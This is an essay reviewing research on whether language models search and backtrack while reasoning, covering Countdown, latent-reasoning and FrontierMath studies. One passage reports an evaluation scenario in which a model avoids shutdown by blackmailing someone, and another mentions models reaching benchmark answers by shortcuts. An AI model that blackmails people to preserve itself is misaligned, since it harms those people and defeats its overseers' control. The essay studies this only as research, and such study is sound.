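The backtracking model learned the faults of the search it imitated, which partly explains the Countdown result. That search, a depth-first program, solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model already solved 51%. Making the model larger didn't help. The model trained on clean solutions had no prescribed order to follow and found most of its solutions in fewer than ten attempts.

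The backtracking model also wrote down more of its search than it needed to. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the search traces, so that the model had to look one step ahead in its activations, it solved 124 of the 200 puzzles instead of 102, which is about the level of independent attempts.

The two games also differ in depth. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. To test whether depth matters, Qin and colleagues made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, and the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The advantage of backtracking then shrank for the 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

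Depth probably matters because an independent attempt has to get every choice right in one go, which is much less likely over fifty choices than over three. A solver that backtracks can keep its correct choices and replace the wrong ones.

Independent attempts also need a checker to identify a correct solution. In Countdown, a few lines of code can check each one. When Qin and colleagues instead took the model's most frequent solution, accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt. Voting suits Countdown poorly because its puzzles often have several correct solutions, but the need for a checker still limits this kind of search.

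### How much does going back add?

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, separated recognising a dead end from returning to an earlier state. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on correct Countdown solutions and on partial solutions that ended in a wrong step followed by a backtrack token. This trained the model to produce the token after a wrong step, but not to produce the wrong step itself. A separate program then sampled several continuations, removed the last step from some of those that ended in the backtrack token, and had the model generate a new one. Finally, the program chose the solution that the model gave the highest probability.

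| Training data | How the system answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | One answer | 28.6% |
| Clean solutions and flagged errors | One answer | 28.9% |
| Clean solutions and flagged errors | 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% |
| Clean solutions and flagged errors | 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from sampling many answers and using the model's own judgement to choose among them. Backtracking added about three points, and backtracking more than once added little more because the second round of attempts was less varied. This result, from a game with three moves, fits Qin and colleagues' finding that starting afresh works well. It also shows that a model can do some of the checking itself.

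Yang and colleagues compare their best result with the 57.5% that Stream of Search reached after further training. They also cite 69.0% for *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), which inserts steps of the correct solution into the model's own failed searches and trains the model on the edited searches. These comparisons are rough because the models differ and Yang and colleagues' system uses an external program to run the search.

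They then trained the model on the correct solutions the search had found. After one round, the model's accuracy with a single answer and no search rose to nearly that of the full search. A model can therefore learn to produce directly what it first found by trial and error, and a later trace without any backtracking may succeed because of earlier search.

### One long trace or many short ones in larger models

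Results from larger models mostly fit the idea that sequential search helps when later steps depend on many earlier ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved that for some problems about connections in a graph, one long trace can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks that require many steps in a row. Taking the majority answer from parallel samples, with as many tokens as a reasoning trace, improved results only marginally and did far worse than writing out the steps.

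Parallel attempts do better than one long attempt on some mathematical and programming benchmarks. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small reasoning models with 16,000 tokens per question. Splitting the tokens among independent traces gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. This is weak evidence against long traces in general, because a model told to continue after it has finished may have nothing useful left to try.

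*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained to write long reasoning traces and one not. On one programming benchmark, eight attempts by the non-reasoning version came within 0.2 percentage points of a single attempt by the reasoning version and took less than half the time and energy. On another, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher and took similar time and energy. Neither approach was better on every benchmark. As in Countdown, the researchers could check the attempts, here by running the programs on public tests.

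When answers can't be checked, improving one answer in successive steps may work better than generating several in parallel. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that this approach beat voting among parallel answers at equal compute in several families of open models.

### Four habits and reinforcement learning

In all the Countdown experiments above, people first gave the models examples of search or of correct solutions. But reasoning models get much of their training from an outcome reward, so a more relevant question is where search comes from when nobody demonstrates it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by giving Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both models started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about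 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' traces:

- verification, such as noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals, such as first making a useful intermediate number
- working backwards from the target, for example by looking for its factors

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted how often each habit appeared. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the reinforcement learning, and its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed few of the habits throughout. This comparison alone is weak evidence, since the two models differ in many ways.

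The researchers therefore taught the models the habits before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on 1,000 solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed particular habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more during reinforcement learning. Longer text alone was not enough, since Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35% when the examples contained an empty trace or placeholder tokens of the same length. The empty traces even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits.

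In another test, every example displayed the habits but ended in a wrong solution, and Llama improved just as much as it did with correct examples. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than the correctness of the solutions. This is convincing as a claim about the examples used before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. A model that tries something, checks it and tries again will sometimes reach the target, and training then reinforces those traces. But the experiment doesn't show that correct steps are unimportant in the finished model, because the later training rewarded correct answers thousands of times.

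The examples may also have mainly taught Llama about Countdown. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that displayed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's training on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It improved only to a limited extent with the same amount of mathematical text containing few of the habits.

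When the examples contained all four habits, training made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoals and working backwards rarer. This makes sense for a short puzzle whose result is easy to check. Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed attempts and wrote one attempt after another until it reached the target. If phrases such as "let's verify" had improved the answers, dropping them should have made the answers worse. The attempts themselves probably improved the answers, which supports the claim that the reasoning is functional better than the counts of habits do.

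However, the evidence that the model uses its written checks is indirect, because nobody changed a result partway through one of these traces to see whether the model would keep searching after a false failure or stop after a false success.

Qin and colleagues found a similar advantage for models that already search. They trained both of their Countdown models further with an outcome reward, using the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The backtracking model went from solving 51% of the puzzles to nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the program it had originally imitated, and its searches became less like that program's. The model trained on clean solutions learned to solve slightly over 40% of the puzzles at the first attempt, but its attempts also became more alike, so giving it more of them no longer helped much.

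### Search without words

Qin and colleagues' shortened traces suggest that a model can do a little of its search in its activations. Models with latent reasoning might do all of it there. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) examined Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn repeats four of its layers, and its training used varying numbers of loops, so the researchers could read off the answer it would give after each loop.

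Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 questions with four options each, put the options in 25 different orders, and tracked the probability it gave each option over 30 loops. Typically, the probability was spread over all four options at first, and then one option took the lead. When asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops and a different one then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

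They report that accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without it. The new answer was correct in 52% of the switches. If the 34% is a relative difference, the model was right about 39% of the time when it didn't switch, compared with 25% for guessing. But the model may have switched mainly on questions it was more likely to get right anyway, so the 34% doesn't measure how much backtracking helped.

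In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with 25% for chance, but their breakdown includes only the three wrong options, so a third would be a fairer baseline. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, which would be remarkable, or the breakdown omits the cases in which it did and so makes the switching look better than it was.

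Huginn's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. We would expect this from a search, but also from a process that weighs four options at once and needs longer when they are close. Huginn was given all the options and did not have to generate any states or moves, so a change in its leading option is much weaker evidence of search than a Countdown trace. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn while it did arithmetic and found little sign of them. Extra loops improved Huginn's GSM8K score only marginally and left it far below models that write out their steps.

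Cheng and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*. They trained small four-layer transformers to identify which of two points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a starting point. Two of the models fed their final activations back in as the next input six times and were never shown any intermediate steps. The training problems needed three to six links, and the test problems needed seven to twelve. Those two models did best on the test problems.

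The researchers then swapped two links at a chosen distance from the start, so that the other point became the reachable one, and copied a single latent state from the altered problem into the original. In one of the latent models, which could use only its latent states when answering, this often switched the answer to that of the altered problem. Copying an early state was enough when the swap was close to the start, but swaps further away required copying a later state. The model appears to have worked outwards from the start and kept track of the points it could reach, much as breadth-first search does. Cui and Ye lack this kind of evidence, in which changing a state changes the answer as predicted.

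In the same tests, a model that wrote out its steps did worst on the long problems. Like the clean-solution model in the Stream of Search experiment, it had seen only the shortest correct path in training. It often chose its first step based on how many links led in and out of a point, and it had seen no examples of recovering from a bad choice. The comparison therefore shows that latent search can beat written steps without search, but it doesn't show whether latent search beats written search.

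Claims about search in other latent models call for similar caution. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), Coconut, which feeds activations back in one step at a time, enables breadth-first exploration. But Cheng and Zhang cite work that found similar patterns in models without this feedback, and found that the patterns did not always affect the answer. The performance results are more encouraging. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that relatively small recurrent models have solved Sudoku and maze problems by repeatedly refining their activations.

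A network can therefore search without words if it can feed its results back in and continue from there. An ordinary transformer can do this only by writing tokens, so a search too long for its layers has to go through the text. The functional claim remains plausible for such models. But when one of them solves a puzzle that requires search, it may have done some of the search in its activations, and the text may show only part of what it tried.

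## Search in the traces of reasoning models

Outside puzzles like Countdown, the signs of search in a reasoning model's trace are mostly phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". A model might write "wait" because it is about to drop an approach, or only because the word is common in the traces it was trained on. DeepSeek-R1 could easily have learned the word this way. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek filtered some of R1's training text and had people correct it. The humanlike patterns in R1's traces may therefore partly reflect what DeepSeek chose to keep.

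### Labelling sentences by what they do

The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students solving unfamiliar mathematical problems while thinking aloud. He divided their work into stages, which he called episodes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied his scheme to DeepSeek-R1 by giving each sentence of a trace one of seven labels. For 17 × 24, sentences with these labels might be:

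- reading: "I need to find 17 × 24."
- analysing: "24 is 20 + 4, so the product has two parts."
- planning: "Next I'll multiply each part by 17."
- implementing: "17 × 20 = 340."
- exploring: "Maybe a difference of squares would be quicker."
- verifying: "408 ÷ 24 is 17, so that's right."
- monitoring: "But wait."

The scheme is useful here because it separates exploring from monitoring. A bare "wait" doesn't count as trying something else.

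Two of the researchers each tested the labelling rules on five of R1's solutions, and the rules were then revised. Three trained annotators labelled the rest, for a total of 3,087 sentences from 38 problems in the SAT, an American college admission test. When GPT-4.1 was given the same rules and some examples, its labels matched the human ones for 68% of all sentences and 81% of a smaller test set.

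Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, extended this to 15 models and 100 olympiad-level problems. They added an eighth label for stating the answer and had GPT-5 label all 410,991 sentences. GPT-5's labels matched human labels 86% of the time on the solutions that people had also labelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. GPT-5 gave the same label to 91% of the sentences that people had labelled as exploring, but only 72% of those they had labelled as monitoring.

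The models differed most in how much they explored. The table compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. The first four rows show two pairs of closely related models.

| Model | Tokens per problem | Exploring | Verifying | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 12,931 | 11.6% | 10.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2,649 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 65.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 9,957 | 11.6% | 8.9% | 37.5% |
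| Phi-4 | 1,316 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,250 | 9.2% | 10.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 690 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 40.8% |

Qwen3-32B used about 1,500 tokens per problem for exploring with reasoning on, and 26 with it off. Reasoning models also often went from exploring to monitoring and back, or from verifying back to exploring, while ordinary models mostly went straight to the calculation. Li and colleagues could label only the final answers of o1-mini and o3-mini, because OpenAI doesn't show their traces. These answers contained about as little exploring as the ordinary models' solutions.

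These shares describe how a model writes and are weak evidence of how well it searches. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's output, used 13.2% of its tokens for exploring and 11.4% for verifying, slightly more than R1 did. A small model can evidently learn to write in this style from examples. On 50 easy school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B used 56% of its tokens for verifying, although there were probably few errors to find.

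Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models to see what distinguishes correct solutions. The features were the length of the trace, the share of each label, and how often one label followed another. The regression gives a positive weight to features associated with correct answers and a negative weight to those associated with wrong ones.

The strongest sign of success was a move from exploring to monitoring (weight +0.41), followed by a move from exploring to analysing (+0.31). The strongest sign of failure was a large share of exploring (−0.54). Moves from exploring straight to verifying (−0.45) or to an answer (−0.41) were also signs of failure. Li and colleagues conclude that successful traces follow up guesses with reflection and further analysis, while unsuccessful ones keep guessing or settle on an answer too soon.

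This is a reasonable description of good search, but the regression can't show that these moves cause correct answers. Harder problems probably lead to both more exploring and more errors, and the regression doesn't control for difficulty. The strongest positive sign also depends on GPT-5 recognising monitoring, the label on which it agreed with people least. Testing whether a sentence affects the answer requires changing the sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

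### Rerunning a trace from each sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a trace affects the answer. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model trained on R1's output, and ten hard mathematical problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

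For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second set of continuations, the model wrote a new sentence in its place and carried on from there. Often the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning, as measured by a separate language model. The importance of sentence S_i is then

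importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the answer when the model keeps the sentence, A′ is the answer when it writes T_i instead, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 if the sentence doesn't change the probabilities of the answers. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence and in 30% without it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

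One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits except the first 6, which needs only three (110). The model started with 20, which counts four for every digit, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It calculated 419,430, found that this takes 19 binary digits, noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and finally traced the error to the leading zero.

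This looks like search, and the reruns show that the change of approach mattered. Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model after that sentence and making it answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model still had to do the whole conversion.

Across the 20 traces, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked. Sentences that recalled a fact, did a calculation or explicitly checked something mattered less. Bogdan and colleagues found the same order for plans, doubts, facts and calculations in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But when they made the model answer immediately, calculations were the most important.

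The two results are compatible. Once the plan is to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will almost always calculate 6 × 65,536, however it words the step. Rerunning the trace from that sentence therefore usually repeats the calculation, leaving too few different replacements for a reliable estimate. The method finds the points where the reasoning could have gone another way. Later steps may still depend on a number in a low-scoring sentence, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, overwriting a carry usually changed the product.

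The reruns also show which later sentences an earlier sentence makes more likely. In another problem, the model had to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It found 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference". This sentence raised the probability of each of several later checks of the model's work by 0.25 to 0.32.

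But a doubt can trigger real checking without helping the model find its mistake, and here the answer stayed wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, which makes the correct difference 90. One of the checks that the "wait" encouraged was a recount of the hundreds place, which was already correct.

Bogdan and colleagues tried two further methods. First, they blocked attention from all later sentences to a single sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. In the base-16 trace, blocking the sentence in which the model noticed the conflict between 19 and 20 had an especially strong effect on the later sentence that returned to the conflict. Second, they looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and found that these heads mostly attended to plans, doubts and checks. The model normally solved 64% of a set of problems.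 With 512 of its 1,920 heads switched off, accuracy fell to 28% when the researchers chose the heads that concentrate most, and to 37% when they chose others from the same layers. The difference is statistically significant, but switching off 128 heads had no clear effect with either choice.

The methods agreed only weakly. A sentence's importance in the reruns had a correlation of 0.22 with the attention it received and 0.20 with its importance as measured by hiding sentences. I would therefore not rely on any of these methods to judge a single sentence. The general finding about plans and doubts rests on only ten problems.

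### When a removed idea comes back

Rerunning a trace with one sentence replaced can underestimate that sentence's importance, because a model that doesn't write "let me convert to decimal" at one point may still suggest the conversion three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore reran the trace each time a removed idea returned, and measured the answers only in traces where it never came back.

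The main tests used a scenario in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. With the original method, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. With the stricter one, sentences that stated a plan stood out because they were hard to remove and their absence had a large effect. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and their absence made almost no difference. The stricter method addresses a problem that also applies to mathematical search. If a solver drops a good idea and later finds it again, the idea will seem unnecessary.

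The same team also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, suggested an alternative or called for a pause. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that the model itself might have written at that point affected its decision much more than handwritten ones. In mathematical problems, by contrast, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65% of cases and had no effect in 9%, while the model's own sentences changed it in 55% and had no effect in 32%. A language model classified these effects from the text immediately around the insertion, so the new plan may have lasted only a sentence or two. Still, if the model wrote "wait" purely out of habit, it should have carried on as before more often.

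Another result suggests that a model's use of "wait" depends on how the solution is going. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. In the traces they studied, the word appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it. The model apparently had less reason to reconsider when it already had a suggested answer.

### Many traces of one problem

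A model may take different routes through the same problem in different traces, so other researchers have combined 1,000 traces of the same problem into one graph. They mostly used traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They grouped sentences with the same meaning, so that "2 + 1 = 3" and "1 + 2 = 3" became one point in the graph, and each trace became a path from the question to an answer.

If the paths have any regular structure, the beginning of a trace should help predict whether it will end correctly. To test this, the researchers found the 20 stored traces that best matched the beginning and averaged their outcomes, giving more weight to closer matches. They then compared the prediction with the results of 150 continuations. Across six puzzles, predictions from the graph were about as accurate as those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it could read 20 complete traces, but neither was very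 accurate. Guessing 50% every time beat several of the other methods, including one that matched sentences without grouping them.

A second kind of graph shows whole strategies. A language model read about 100 of the traces, listed the strategies in them, and gave keywords for each. A program then used the keywords to mark where a trace changed strategy. When the problem was to minimise x² + y² given x + y = 10, traces that began with calculus, completing the square or a standard inequality all converged on x = y. For the base-16 number, the two strategies were converting to decimal and counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. Many traces went back and forth between them, and at least one switched six times.

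Switching between two methods can be a sensible way to check an answer, especially here, where one method has a trap. But the keywords show that the model mentioned a strategy again, not whether it learned anything by returning to it. The prediction test doesn't settle this either, because it used the graph of similar sentences, not the graph of strategies.

### Going over the same ground

Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often doesn't seem to keep track of what it has tried, which a good search would do. They divided its traces into a statement of the problem, a first attempt that ends in a provisional answer, a series of reconsiderations, and a final decision. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces this way, and the researchers inspected the labels. The first attempt was usually the longest part. Some of the reconsiderations tried a new approach and carried it through, but many were short and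 went back to something R1 had already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

R1 rechecks its answers even on trivial problems. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half that much white, R1 got 3 on its first attempt. It then reconsidered three times what "half that much" might refer to, and got 3 each time.

In a harder problem, eight people sit around a round table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Rotations count as the same seating. R1 first treated the three as one person, which leaves six to arrange around the table in 5! = 120 ways. The three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within their group, which gives the correct answer, 720. R1 then tried fixing Pierre's seat and putting the other two on either side of him, and got 2 × 120 = 240. This leaves out the seatings in which Pierre sits at one end of the group.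 R1 flagged the discrepancy between 240 and 720, but its thirteenth reconsideration still reached 240 by much the same argument, and its twentieth reached 480.

Trying a second method and comparing the results was a good idea, but R1 kept repeating that method without checking what the method left out, so the conflict gave it little new information. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain this. In a separate test, Marjanović and colleagues told R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems, and then repeat the fact. In the runs where R1 did choose a fact at the start, it repeated it correctly nearly 85% of the time.

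They also studied whether longer traces give better answers. They had R1 attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 50 times and sorted the traces for each problem by length. On average, accuracy first rose with length and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 was always right with up to 6 digits and almost always failed with more than 12, whatever the length of the trace.

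Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations for the wrong answers at the end of very long traces. R1 may start on a wrong path and never find a better one, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check, and settle on another. They give an example of each but don't measure how often either happens. The first problem requires more varied attempts, and the second requires better checks.

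Comparing traces of the same problem is fairer than comparing traces of easy problems with those of hard ones, which the regression on Schoenfeld's labels did. But the researchers didn't control the length of the traces in this experiment. A trace may be long because R1 made an early mistake and was trying to recover, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have helped. When they did limit length, on the easy problems in GSM8K, much of the text was unnecessary. R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average for these problems, and stopping it after about half as many hardly reduced its accuracy.

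### Puzzles that grow until the models fail

The best-known case against search in reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They used four puzzles that can be made larger step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing, and rearranging stacked blocks. A simulator checked every move of each solution.

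Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely changed the size at which they failed.

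Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began partly as a joke and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply contains mistakes of its own, but it correctly objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. They had six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, and the evaluation still counted the models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles require more moves than a model can write out. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one.

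*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested these objections in July 2025. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time. Eight discs take 255 moves, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. Another reply from that month, *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* by Song and colleagues, gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.

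The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because a simple rule gives every move, so a solver that knows the rule never has to try alternatives or backtrack. It does have to apply the rule without error, and even at 99.9% accuracy per move it would complete the 1,023 moves for ten discs only about 36% of the time. The success with 100 pairs in the river crossing probably doesn't show search either, since a solution that long has to follow a repeating pattern. The models Apple tested, which included R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

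The shorter traces are harder to reconcile with search, because a solver that searches should usually try more as a problem gets harder, at least until it nears its token limit. Token counts can't show whether the models recognised that writing out every move would take too long, as some of their outputs stated, or gave up without a good reason.

The reruns remain the strongest evidence for search in reasoning models because they show that choosing a different plan at the same point changes the answer. They also show that doubts lead to further checks. It is much less clear that the result of a check decides what a model tries next. The experiment that hid the conflict between 19 and 20 supports this for one trace, but none of these experiments replaced a correct check with a failed one to see whether the model would try something else. The claims that R1 repeats itself and sometimes rejects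 correct answers come from reading its traces, and a model that has already settled on an answer in its activations could write the same text.

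## Unusual routes to answers that were already known

A model that solves 17 × 24 as (20.5 − 3.5)(20.5 + 3.5) uses a different method from the one most people learn at school. This suggests an argument that models reason functionally. If the model had recalled the standard solution, it would have written it, so when it reaches the right answer by another route, something in the process must have found that route. The argument requires only a correct answer and an expert who knows how people usually solve the problem, not access to the network's activations.

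An unusual route to a known answer rules out only recall of the familiar solution. The model may have recalled a less familiar one, such as one that uses the difference of two squares, an old trick of mental arithmetic. It may have guessed the answer and filled in a route that no textbook would contain. Or it may have reached the answer in its activations before writing the trace, so that the trace played no part in finding it. This last explanation is most plausible for problems that a model can solve without writing anything, which now include some nontrivial ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough guess that, without a written trace, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes about half the time.

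### Twenty-nine traces from o3-mini

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by mathematicians, most of which take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs it with funding from OpenAI. In *Beyond benchmark scores* (June 2025), Ho, Denain and Glazer reported what fourteen mathematicians found when they read 29 traces that o3-mini-high wrote on these problems. OpenAI ran the model and supplied the raw traces, 13 of which ended in a correct answer.

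The mathematicians agreed that the model knew a great deal, and on about two thirds of the traces they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. It often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had disguised which technique was needed. In those cases the model recalled the theorem but not a solution, since it still had to recognise that the theorem applied.

One mathematician called o3-mini-high a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". It looked for quick experiments that would help it understand a problem, wrote code when it needed to calculate, and worked from particular cases towards a general rule. Its language was often imprecise, and it skipped awkward special cases. In one trace, it reached a correct conjecture this way and, without trying to prove it, used it to get the right answer.

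Ho and colleagues use "cheesing" to mean getting the answer without all the reasoning the problem was supposed to require. They found it in a "substantial minority" of the 13 correct traces. More than half received the best score, for no cheesing at all, so at most six involved any.

In the failed attempts, one mathematician noticed that the model had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after trying them. About three quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only about 18% of the wrong solutions were very close to correct. One of these, on the ways of writing a number as a sum, lacked just a final summation.

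The study has important limits because Ho and colleagues did not have all the traces from OpenAI's run and did not investigate whether the traces were faithful. The mathematicians could recognise an experiment in a trace, but nobody changed its result to see whether the model's answer would change.

The model is also long out of date. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

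The complaints about o3-mini-high's creativity may therefore no longer apply, but models can still earn points on FrontierMath through shortcuts. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets the point if the answer is correct, even without a proof.

### Guessing a rule from five cases

A small problem shows what a model does when it guesses a general rule from a few cases. Ten points lie on a circle, and a straight line joins every pair, with no three lines crossing at the same spot inside the circle. Into how many regions do the lines divide the circle?

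Drawing the circle with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number seems to double each time, which would make 512 regions for 10 points.

Another way to continue the sequence is to take differences. The differences between neighbouring terms are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Repeating the step gives 1, 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, and finally 1. If this last difference stays at 1, the sequence continues with 31, 57, 99, 163 and 256.

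The correct answer is 256. Both guesses fit all five drawings, and the more obvious one is wrong by a factor of two.

This is a kind of reasoning because the answer depends on the cases. If someone changed the 16 to 15 in a half-finished trace, a model using differences should answer 130 instead of 256. In a trace like this, the model stores intermediate results and tries out rules, as the functional claim describes. But the trace doesn't prove the answer, because infinitely many rules fit any five numbers.

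A proof has to explain where the regions come from. The circle starts as one region, and each line and each crossing adds one more. Every pair of points gives a line and every set of four points gives exactly one crossing, so 10 points give 1 + 45 + 210 = 256 regions. The fourth row of differences stays constant because each crossing comes from a set of four points.

A solver who doesn't look for a proof can still make a sixth drawing. It has 31 regions, not the 32 that doubling predicts, so the doubling rule is wrong. Conjecture works much better when the solver tests the guess on a new case before relying on it.

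FrontierMath's problem writers tried to make their answers hard to guess, and sometimes the obvious pattern is misleading. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one writer who thought models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and the truth turned out to be more subtle.

### Solutions that the expert did not know

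Experts can judge a route unusual only by comparing it with the routes they know. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, avoiding much of the work that the problem's author had intended. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* traces this shortcut to a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. If the preprint had not been found, the solution would have looked like a strong example of a model devising its own method.

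Access to the literature can matter a lot. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Current models also don't always make clear what they have borrowed. First Proof (2026) had experts grade solutions to ten research problems with known proofs, and the experts found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.

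Changing a problem can help test whether a model is recalling the answer. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Recalling the answer to the first version would not have been enough to solve the second, though a known method might work for both. The same model solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could access, so memorised benchmark answers are unlikely to explain its score.

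Two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, are better examples of unusual routes. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to both were valid, but Pantone noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The numerical techniques may well not have been new to the model, though it still had to find out that they would work on these problems. People often solve new problems this way too.

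### Doubling a square

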